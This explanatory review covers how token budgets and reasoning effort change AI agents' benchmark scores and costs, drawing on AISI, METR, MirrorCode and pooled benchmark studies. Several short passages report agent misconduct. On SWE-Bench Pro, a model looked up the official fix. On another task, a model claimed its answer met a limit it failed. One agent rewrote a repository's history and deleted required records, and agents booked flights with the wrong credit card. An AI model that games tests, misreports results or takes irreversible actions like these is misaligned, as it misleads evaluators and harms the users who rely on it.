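Tests can also stop at too low an effort setting. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) measures scientific judgement by scoring the ranges that models give for experimental quantities. On 38 of its tasks, a Claude Opus model scored 2.9 times better at high effort than at its default setting, and 28 times better at extra-high effort. A test that ended at high effort would have missed most of this gain. The median output grew from 5,100 tokens at high effort to 47,000 at extra-high effort.

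## Measurements on long agentic tasks

An agent that repairs software or works through a simulated computer network may take hundreds of steps. More inference compute allows more reasoning at each step, which effort settings influence, and more steps, which the total token budget limits. Most experiments on long tasks have varied only one of these, and raising the token budget has produced clearer gains than raising the effort setting.

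### Why a long task needs a minimum of compute

Because an agent rereads its record at every call, a long task can use many tokens even if each step is short. Suppose each step takes one call and adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The first 50 steps then add 100,000 tokens of new text but use about 2.6 million tokens in total. If the agent summarises its record at 130,000 tokens, as in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, it does so about every 65 steps and uses about 4.3 million tokens between summaries. A task of 500 steps uses about 33 million.

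A better model may need fewer steps, but it still has to run the commands and make the edits that the job requires. A cap of 2.5 million tokens stops this imaginary agent after 49 steps, however skilled it is, and a cap of 50 million stops it after about 750.

AISI looked for such a minimum in real runs. For each task that at least one agent had solved, it took the successful run with the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. The data covered 11 models on 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks and 20 models on 211 software tasks from METR. The minimum token count grew as a power of human time, with a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. This means that when a task takes a person ten times as long, the minimum is about five to ten times as high.

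AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. From a minute to an hour, these figures rise about 1,000-fold, while the fitted exponent of 1.0 implies a 60-fold rise. The exponent and the round figures can't both hold over the whole range, and the round figures are probably less precise.

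The fit includes only solved tasks, and each run had a token cap, so the long tasks that need the most tokens are missing. That makes the slope look too shallow. But short tasks probably have more successful runs to choose from, which lowers their minimum token count and makes the slope look too steep. AISI also notes that results vary widely around the trend and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

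### Cyber tasks with larger budgets

If the minimum token budget rises with task length, a fixed budget will cut off the longest tasks first. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, fits this pattern. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of expert time.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, shows the effect on scores most clearly. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private tasks, and Irregular gave them up to 1,000 turns on its own tasks. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than earlier models did.

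McFadyen and colleagues later analysed similar AISI runs by ten models on 71 short cyber tasks, and every model was still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, scored by how many of 32 milestones a model reached, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already reached most of the milestones. These curves come from five attempts per model at a single task, so their exact shape is uncertain.

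As the token budget grows, the cost per success first falls and then rises. AISI and Irregular calculated this cost by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. It is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds, and it rises again at large budgets because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Even so, an average attempt under the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10.

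### Time horizons depend on the budget

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. AISI uses a rate of 80% for its cyber tasks. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

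The frontier horizon grew sevenfold, which is a large increase but less than the budget alone would allow. With an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, 20 times as many tokens would cover the minimum for tasks at least 20 times as long. The comparison is rough, because the minimum comes from the luckiest or most efficient run, while the horizon requires an 80% success rate. Still, it suggests that something besides the budget, probably mistakes, stopped many of the longer attempts.

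The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to improve. Earlier AISI work with 2.5 million tokens per task found that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models of the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months. A low cap therefore understates the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones.

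AISI estimated the low-budget horizons by counting any success that came after the limit as a failure. This may somewhat overstate the difference between the two horizons, as METR's comparison of a day's work with a week's suggests.

### Larger tasks or worse value

Agents complete longer tasks than they did a year ago, and they use many more tokens to do so. People interpret this increase in token use in two ways.

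On one view, agents use more compute on larger jobs because those jobs take more work, just as a person costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour job as for a one-hour job. The agent's cost should then be measured as a share of the human cost. If an older agent costs 2% of the human wage on one-hour tasks and a newer one costs 2% on eight-hour tasks, the eightfold increase in tokens reflects the size of the job. Extra compute is making up for a lack of ability only if the share rises. The share can't keep rising for long, because there is little reason to use an agent that costs more than a person.

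The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), argues that the share has been rising. He used a METR chart that plots each model's 50% time horizon against the cost of its runs, and calculated an hourly cost by dividing the cost by the horizon. The cheapest point on each model's curve, which Ord calls its sweet spot, ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour.

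Costs were much higher near the limit of each model's ability. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to flatten, and o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate, on 90-minute tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The longer task therefore cost about $240, compared with about $10 for the shorter one, though it was less than three times as long.

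Ord's analysis is partly compatible with the first view. Below the sweet spot, a model's horizon grows faster than its cost, so longer tasks cost less per hour. But models with longer horizons at the sweet spot also tended to have higher hourly costs there, which the size of the job can't explain.

Ord calls the evidence for rising hourly costs moderate. The correlation is weak, the chart covers only some models, and he suspects that it overstates OpenAI's prices. Some models also gave no answer until their budget had almost run out, so the chart understates what they could do with a smaller budget.

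Human hours may also be a poor measure of value. *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* includes the argument that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. If so, an agent with a higher hourly cost could still be the better purchase.

### How failures raise the cost of long tasks

Both views can be right about the same agent, because its cheapest success costs less than its average one. *Agent economics* describes a 2025 analysis in which Ord assumed a constant chance of a fatal mistake per unit of task length. Under this assumption, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

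Suppose each attempt by this agent costs $5 for every hour the task would take a human, and a user repeats failed attempts until one succeeds. For a task that would take a human t hours, the average total cost is 5t × 2^t dollars.

| Human time | Successful attempt alone | Average cost including failures | Human at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $5 | $10 | $120 |
| 2 hours | $10 | $40 | $240 |
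| 4 hours | $20 | $320 | $480 |
| 8 hours | $40 | $10,240 | $960 |

The successful attempt costs the same per hour regardless of task length, much as AISI found for the cheapest runs. When failed attempts are included, the agent's cost rises from one twelfth of the human cost on a one-hour task to more than ten times the human cost on an eight-hour task. This also assumes that the user can recognise a success at no cost.

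Real costs probably rise less steeply. *On economics of A(S)I agents* uses a different failure curve, which it attributes to Hamilton and under which the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Costs then grow more slowly, though still faster than task length.

### METR's comparison with human spending

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement on an optimisation problem. Agents are better value than people below that budget and worse value above it.

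METR measured how much human work went into improvements on the NanoGPT speedrun. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their improvements, which together cut training time by 9.8%, took about 140 hours. A language model's estimates of the work behind each contribution, corrected against the contributors' answers, gave about 16 hours per 1% improvement. METR valued this work at $150 an hour and rounded the result to $2,500 per 1%. The rate barely changed as the record fell from about three minutes to a minute and a half.

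Six models then started from the March 2026 record and spent up to $10,000 each over about five days. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were only noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the record by about 1% and 1.5%, which METR equates to one or two human contributions.

The newer models kept improving in proportion to the logarithm of spending, well into the thousands of dollars, so each doubling of the agent's budget added about the same amount. Doubling the human budget doubled the improvement, so the person eventually overtakes the agent even though the agent keeps improving.

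The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 is more than METR spent on any run, so it must assume that Opus 4.8 would have made little further progress.

At large budgets, the data on this task fit the view that extra spending buys worse value. The data also support the view that agents handle more work as they improve, because the newer models made progress at budgets where the older ones made none. Both conclusions are tentative, since METR reports one run per model on one problem. The starting record already included some work by agents, which may have used up the improvements that agents find most easily. METR thinks that running experiments more efficiently would cost less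 but would not raise the largest improvement by much.

The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas worth adopting, but described the work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, many of them small adjustments to the same few settings.

### MirrorCode

Results are more favourable for software with an exact specification. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether a model can rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include compression tools, interpreters and bioinformatics software. The model can run the original program on any input, read its documentation and score its own version against visible tests. To pass, its version must also produce exactly the right output on hidden tests, which make up about a third of the total.

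Claude Opus 4.7 spent $251 and 14 hours rebuilding gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Many software benchmarks allow roughly $1 to $10 of inference per task, which would have been too little to show this result. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same task. Assuming a 40-hour week, the agent cost between $0.37 and $3.14 per human hour, which is at the low end of Ord's sweet spots although the task is far longer.

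The figure makes the agent look somewhat better than it is, because it comes from a successful run and leaves out the cost of failures. The best versions of gotree also passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI counts as nearly perfect but short of its standard for a solved task. Models have probably also seen the original open-source code during training. Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, because models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on others that did.

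Ability still limits what models can do when money does not. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the benchmark's developers as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

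A single run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and 7 days per attempt, so the time limit would stop such a run even if it had tokens left. For long serial work, a deadline can restrict a model more than a token cap.

How far MirrorCode represents other software work is unclear, since few real projects come with a working copy of the finished product to test against. In a reply under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, METR said the tasks turned out to be less representative of its existing suite than it had hoped.

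### Higher effort often brings no gain

Experiments that raise an agent's reasoning effort are less encouraging than those that give it a larger budget. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. It tests Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 with reasoning off and at high effort, and o4-mini at low and high effort.

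Higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. According to the paper's abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is a stronger claim if some of those 21 were ties. If effort made no difference and gains and losses were equally likely, 21 or more comparisons without a gain would still occur about one time in five. So the result is good evidence that higher effort did not generally help these 2025 models, but weak evidence that it reduced their accuracy.

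Newer models also respond unevenly to more effort. *Parthenon Law* (2026) tested agents on ten hard legal tasks with 545 grading criteria. GPT-5.5 improved from medium to high effort and got worse at extra-high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at medium than at low or high, and slightly better still at maximum. On a few legal matters, accuracy at the top setting was less than half its medium level because the extra reasoning reinforced a wrong approach. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) tested two agents that searched for good predictive models. As effort rose, they used more tokens and wrote longer code but improved on only some measures.

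Some scores stay flat across effort levels only because the tasks are too easy. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored the same at all five effort levels on two software tasks, both of which it already solved in full at the default level.

Part of the apparent benefit of more reasoning can come from the model looking up the answer more often, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* reports that the model looked up the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. Removing that history and restricting internet access cut its success rate at extra-high effort from 77.3% to 59.1%.

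### Why effort and total compute can move apart

Effort settings are a poor guide to how much compute an agent uses, because an agent that reasons less may take more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls on average with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. The tasks were 4.6 times as expensive with reasoning off, because the agent reread a growing record many more times.

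At the other end of the scale, more reasoning usually came with longer runs. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting, raising effort from low to extra-high increased its average number of calls from 14.7 to 28.4 and its cost from $0.27 to $1.24. The extra steps brought no benefit because the agent had already solved these tasks at low effort.

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) describes a case in which extra reasoning saved about as many tokens as it used. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of its sequences of five tool-using tasks at low effort and all of them at high effort, with almost no change in total tokens. In a harder version, completion rose from 10% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 5 used the most tokens per solved task at low effort, because it wasted so many on failed searches.

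Under a tight token budget, however, an agent that uses most of its tokens to plan has fewer left for running commands and seeing the results. Under a deadline, reasoning also takes time away from acting, as it did for the models playing League of Legends. Longer reasoning can also force an agent to summarise its record more often.

Extra reasoning sometimes helps by changing what an agent decides to try. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gave agents four hours to improve a method for training models, then tested each proposal in a twelve-hour training run. At the lowest reasoning effort, 8% of proposals changed the learning algorithm itself, and the rest adjusted things like budgets and logging. At the highest effort, 64% changed the algorithm. The paper concludes that effort helped by leading more agents to attempt the changes that improve results, not by making the attempts themselves better.

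### Feedback, reversible errors and length

These results mostly fit AISI's suspicion that extra compute helps most where a model can check its work. In the cyber tests, an agent could see whether its actions had worked, and in MirrorCode it could compare its output with the original program's. Feedback in the NanoGPT contest was much noisier.

Checking helps only if the agent checks the right thing. On Terminal-Bench command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both low and high effort, it made about twice as many checks at high effort. It also checked more at high effort on tasks that it failed at both settings. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its answer met a numerical limit, but the answer failed the official test of that limit, while the low-effort run passed.

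With a reliable check, users can also spend less. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* tested starting every task at the lowest effort and raising it only after a verified failure. This method, which requires a way to verify results, matched or beat the highest setting for every model and benchmark, and cost less for most of the commercial models.

Whether an agent can undo its mistakes matters just as much. A bad edit to a program can be reversed in a few steps, so a larger budget gives the agent room to recover. Other mistakes can't be undone. When GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software repository, it did more checking in its maximum-effort run than in its lower-effort run, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the test required. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. In tasks like these, each extra step is another chance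 to make an irreversible mistake, so a longer run may be less likely to succeed.

Longer tasks make both problems worse and also raise the minimum budget. The hypothetical 500-step agent would summarise its record seven times, and each summary could drop a detail the agent needs later. AISI reports that older models' performance often levelled off early because they lost track of their progress and failed to recover from errors, so a larger budget mostly increased the cost. Models from November 2025, using the same kind of summaries, made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

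## Evidence from pooled benchmark results

Most experiments on inference compute test only a few models. A pooled analysis looks for patterns in many models' existing scores on public benchmarks and the number of tokens they used. It costs little and covers years of releases, but the runs are not controlled experiments, so models that use more tokens usually differ in other ways.

### Plateaus in every release period

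Ruiloba Portilla (2026) did an analysis of this kind in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, during a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, and the training compute estimates came from Epoch AI. The four main benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long texts. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by output tokens and averaged the ten highest scores in each band.

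For every half-year of releases with enough data, the curves rose and then levelled off or fell. Newer models scored higher at the same token count. The token count of the best-scoring run also tended to grow over time, except on the long-text test. The rising part of the curve did not get consistently steeper or flatter.

These curves differ from the compute curve of a single model because each band contains different models. Suppose model A scores 60 with 1 million tokens and 70 with 10 million, while the weaker model B scores 55 with 10 million and 65 with 100 million. Both models gain 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, but the best score at each token count rises from 60 to 70 and then falls to 65, which looks like a peak at 10 million.

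The average of a band's ten best runs also depends on how many runs the band contains. If one band has 100 runs and another has ten, and scores in both follow the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average will be about 17 points higher in the band with 100. This is because the average there includes only the top tenth of runs rather than all of them. The bands with the most tokens probably contain few runs, which would lower the right-hand end of the curve.

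The pooled runs also cover a limited range of inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla notes that the analysis leaves out repeated sampling, so the curves stop at roughly the compute a single answer uses at the developers' highest settings. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers, scores on Humanity's Last Exam kept rising far beyond the usual budget. A plateau in the pooled data therefore shows where longer single answers stopped helping, but other uses of compute may still help beyond it.

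### The exchange between training and inference compute

Ruiloba Portilla also grouped the runs by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token count. A model with less training compute can match one with more by using more tokens, until its score levels off. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole benchmark, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300.

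From this comparison, Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving a tenfold of training compute costs about 1.4 tenfolds of inference compute. The two token counts give a smaller figure:

log10(1,600,000 / 111,300) = log10(14.4) ≈ 1.16.

A rate of 1.4 would require a 25-fold difference, such as 2.8 million tokens against 111,300. The post does not explain the discrepancy.

The uncertainty in the rate is much larger than the gap between 1.16 and 1.4. Each training group spans half an order of magnitude, so models from two groups an order of magnitude apart can differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. This alone means the rate could be between about 0.8 and 2.3. The training compute of most closed models is also an estimate.

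Tokens are an imperfect measure of compute here as well, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and so use less compute per token. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that the compute for running a model once is close to the square root of its training compute. By that rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute uses about a third as much compute per token, so using 14.4 times as many tokens would take about 4.5 times as much compute, or 0.66 orders of magnitude more.

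Villalobos and Atkinson made their own estimates of the exchange rate before reasoning models existed, and they expected it to depend on the task:

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1–2 tenfolds | About 1 tenfold |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | 2–3 tenfolds | About 2 tenfolds |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 5–6 tenfolds | 3–4 tenfolds |

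Villalobos and Atkinson excluded tasks that need specific facts from the first row, which fits the theory that extra compute cannot supply a fact the model never learned. The last row rests on coding and formal proof alone. They had little confidence in it because they had extrapolated to twice the range of their data and coverage on a set of mathematics problems had levelled off. The ability to check solutions made a large difference in their coding data. When the user could submit only ten of the sampled programs, the trade shrank to about 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one of training compute.

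Ruiloba Portilla considers the 1.4 figure consistent with the first row, and the 1.16 figure is too. But a rate from one score on one science benchmark provides little evidence about the other rows.

Developers can also trade in the other direction, by training more to make the model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still relies on Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate that saving a tenfold of inference compute takes one to two tenfolds of extra training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines both kinds of compute in one budget:

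total = 6ND + 2Nk,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of samples the model draws at inference. A smaller N makes both terms cheaper, which leaves room for more training text and more samples. The paper's fitted scaling laws consistently favour small models trained on far more text than the usual laws recommend.

### Two models released on the same day

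OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together, so comparing them removes differences in release date and developer. The larger model took about nine times as much training compute. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla drew a line from each model's score at low effort to its score at high effort and compared the slopes. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's line was 5.15 times as steep as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, where an agent deals with simulated customers, the smaller model's line was steeper.

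Ruiloba Portilla describes these as gains per additional token, but the slopes are in points per tenfold increase in tokens. Each slope is also fragile because it comes from two scores. If the larger model gained 10.3 points per tenfold and the smaller one 2, the ratio would be 5.15, but one more point for the smaller model would cut it to 3.4. Slopes are even less stable when the effort setting hardly changes the token count. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that it hardly did for either gpt-oss model on six simple reasoning tasks.

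OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores for the same two models on a wider set of tasks. The table shows accuracy or score in per cent, first at low effort and then at high effort. The results for AIME, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are without tools.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 → 91.7 | 50.4 → 92.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 37.4 → 60.7 | 47.9 → 62.4 |
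| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 → 71.5 | 67.1 → 80.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2 → 10.9 | 5.2 → 14.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 80.4 → 85.3 | 85.9 → 90.0 |
| HealthBench | 40.4 → 42.5 | 53.0 → 57.6 |

The larger model gained more from effort on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, and the smaller one gained more on the other four benchmarks. The smaller model's larger gain on AIME was almost inevitable, since it started lower and both models finished near 92%. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models make better use of tokens on harder benchmarks.

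In the table, raising effort from low to high added 42 to 55 points on AIME, while the ninefold increase in training compute added 13 at low effort and less than 1 at high effort. On HealthBench, higher effort added 2 to 5 points and the extra training 13 to 15. The smaller model at high effort scored well below the larger one at low effort, so no effort setting could make up for the difference in training. On GPQA Diamond, higher effort added 13 to 15 points and the extra training 9 to 10. The training gain is in line with the roughly 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute in Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy*, which pools many models.

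These HealthBench gains are consistent with AISI's flat curve for HealthBench Hard, because that curve starts at 16,000 tokens and a single reply at low or high effort probably uses fewer. *Medmarks* (2026), an independent test on medical questions, also found that higher effort helped the gpt-oss models on nearly every dataset.

### Chain-of-thought prompting before reasoning models

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its steps before it answers. It was a common way to use more compute on a single answer before developers trained models to reason. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with answering directly, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Each comparison measured both methods on the same task, so pooling them gives firmer evidence about extra reasoning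 than pooling the scores of unrelated models.

Prompting models to reason step by step raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. The gain reached 66.9 points on the GSM8K word problems, but there was almost none on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

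To find out why, they had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a Python program. Answering directly from the plan gave only a small part of the benefit, working through it step by step gave more, and running it with a program usually gave the most. The written steps thus helped mainly with calculation, which a tool can do more reliably.

OpenAI's AIME results are consistent with this. At low effort, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% without Python and 72.9% with it. Higher effort added 42 points without Python but only 25 with it, though the maximum score of 100% also limits the gain with Python.

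Sprague and colleagues studied only prompting, so their results do not show what much longer reasoning can do. They also note that a fair comparison would give direct answers the same compute, for example by combining several of them.

### Whether reasoning training changed the pattern

Reasoning training seems to have extended the gains to more kinds of task while leaving them much larger in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared reasoning models with their likely non-reasoning counterparts on the benchmarks in its collection. Only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points.

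Scores barely improved on a creative-writing benchmark and on GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photo was taken. Epoch AI suggests that models are easier to train on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, which tests open-ended answers. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so the 10% may understate the share of real tasks that gain nothing.

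More recent papers also find uneven gains. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark in which extra reasoning helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategy games, but helped little or not at all in 72 other domains. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on working out what people believe or intend. In paired comparisons with non-reasoning models, reasoning models did better on one benchmark, worse in every pair on a second, and usually worse on a third.

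A reasoning model has had extra training and also uses more tokens, so these comparisons mix two causes. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separated them for Claude Sonnet 3.7, assuming it began as a version of Sonnet 3.5. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different token counts to estimate its score with as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5 used. He attributed the difference between that estimate and Sonnet 3.5's score to training, and the rest of the gain to the extra tokens.

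| Benchmark | Points from training | Points from more tokens | Share from tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Tokens account for a larger share of the improvement in mathematics than in science questions. Epoch AI attributed about half of the improvement to training and half to tokens. However, it credited training with all of Sonnet 3.7's improvement with extended thinking off, even though the model's answers were two to three times as long as Sonnet 3.5's. Ord's estimate covers one model and depends on his guess about its origin.

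He has also argued that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data behind that claim thin.

### What pooled data cannot separate

Release date complicates comparisons in a pooled dataset because newer models tend to use more tokens and also benefit from better training methods. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model a year newer would need about a third of the inference compute for the same score, or about half an order of magnitude less. If the models trained with 10^24 FLOP were on average a year older than those trained with 10^25, their age could account for nearly half of the 1.16 orders of magnitude.

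The effect of training is just as hard to separate from the effect of token use. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) lists three possible sources of reasoning models' gains in mathematics: more exposure to known benchmark problems, more inference compute, and abilities learned through reinforcement learning. With equal token budgets and repeated attempts, non-reasoning models reached about the same coverage as reasoning models on MATH-500. The paper suggests that reasoning models may do better on newer tests because those tests are harder or fewer of their questions have leaked into training data.

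Leaked questions can distort a compute curve in either direction. If a model has memorized the answer and can produce it in a few tokens, the leak raises scores at low compute and makes extra compute look less useful. If the model can produce the memorized answer only after some reasoning, the leak makes extra compute look more useful.

Effort settings are another problem because the same label can have very different effects on different models. In *Argo-Bench*, going from low to high effort added 10.1 points for Kimi K3 and nothing for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Developers also choose the settings, and they have little reason to offer one that uses more tokens without improving results. The models that appear at high token counts are therefore likely to be the ones that benefit most from them, so a pooled curve can overstate how much the same tokens would help other models.

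## How difficulty and saturated benchmarks distort comparisons between domains

A model's gains on two benchmarks may not be comparable, even at the same inference budgets, because the benchmarks can differ in difficulty as well as subject. A model that already solves 95% of a benchmark can gain at most five percentage points on it, whatever the subject.

Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show how comparing domains by a single benchmark each can mislead. In tests by Zhao, Hooi and Ng, a small amount of reasoning raised its accuracy on SimpleQA from 12.6% to 22.4%, a gain of 9.8 points. Park, Kim and Kim (2026) report in *KCSAT-ML* that reasoning raised its score on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, from 75.3% to 79.4%, a gain of 4.1 points. These two results alone would suggest that reasoning helps recall more than mathematics. But on 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's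 university entrance exam, reasoning raised the model's score from 11.1% to 86.7%, a gain of 75.6 points. Both sets test mathematics, so the subject cannot explain the difference in gains. One cause, as Park and colleagues note, is that the model started much higher on MathVista.

### Points, log-odds and error reduction

Suppose one benchmark rises from 90% to 95% and another from 20% to 35%. In points, the second gain is three times the first. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 90% means odds of 9 and a score of 20% means odds of 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and on that scale the two gains are nearly equal:

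ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.944 − 2.197 ≈ 0.75

ln(0.35/0.65) − ln(0.20/0.80) = −0.619 + 1.386 ≈ 0.77

The first benchmark's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the second's falls from 80% to 65%. The second benchmark gains more percentage points, but the first has the larger error reduction, which is the share of failures that disappears. That share is half on the first benchmark and about 19% on the second. The odds of success roughly double on both.

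Each scale suits a different assumption about what extra compute does. Percentage points count every additional solved task equally, which suits a user who cares how many tasks get solved. Log-odds fit the Rasch model, a standard model of exam results that *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies to coding agents. In this model, the chance of success is σ(θ − β), where θ is the test-taker's ability, β is the task's difficulty, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. If extra compute works like a fixed increase in ability, it adds the same log-odds to every task, easy or hard. Error reduction fits a process that removes a fixed fraction of mistakes, such as a check that catches half of a model's arithmetic slips.

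Measuring gains in log-odds makes easier domains look more responsive to parallel scaling, in which a model makes several independent attempts at each task. Ten attempts raise coverage, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, from 50% to 99.9% on one task and from 1% to 9.6% on another. The log-odds rise by 6.9 on the first task and by 2.3 on the second, although the procedure is identical.

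Converting scores to log-odds does not remove every difference that comes from the choice of benchmark. On that scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 0.23 on MathVista and 3.96 on the Korean exam. The starting score cannot fully explain this gap, and perhaps many MathVista questions need less working out.

### Tasks that no budget solves

Tasks that a model cannot solve at any budget flatten its compute curve, just as tasks it has already solved do. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks are unsolvable for a model, and its score rises from 60 to 68 with more inference compute. The curve seems to level off far below the maximum, but on the other 70 tasks the model went from 86% to 97%. The log-odds gain is 1.7 on those 70 tasks and 0.35 on the whole set.

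Two benchmarks with the same average score can also respond very differently to the same improvement. For example, a model could average 50% by solving every task half the time, or by solving half of the tasks 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Adding 1 to the log-odds of success on every task would raise the first average to 73% and the second to only 52%.

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such extremes are when 26 models answer multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images. The study added compute by using larger models and more tokens per image, not longer reasoning. It paired each question with each series of models, and average accuracy was above 90% in 20.0% of these pairs and below 20% in 30.7%. Between the lowest and highest quarters of compute, the probability that the models gave to the correct option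 rose by 0.239 in the pairs between these thresholds and by 0.014 in the pairs below 20%. Part of this difference comes from grouping the pairs by average accuracy, because a question with an average below 20% cannot have improved much over most of the compute range.

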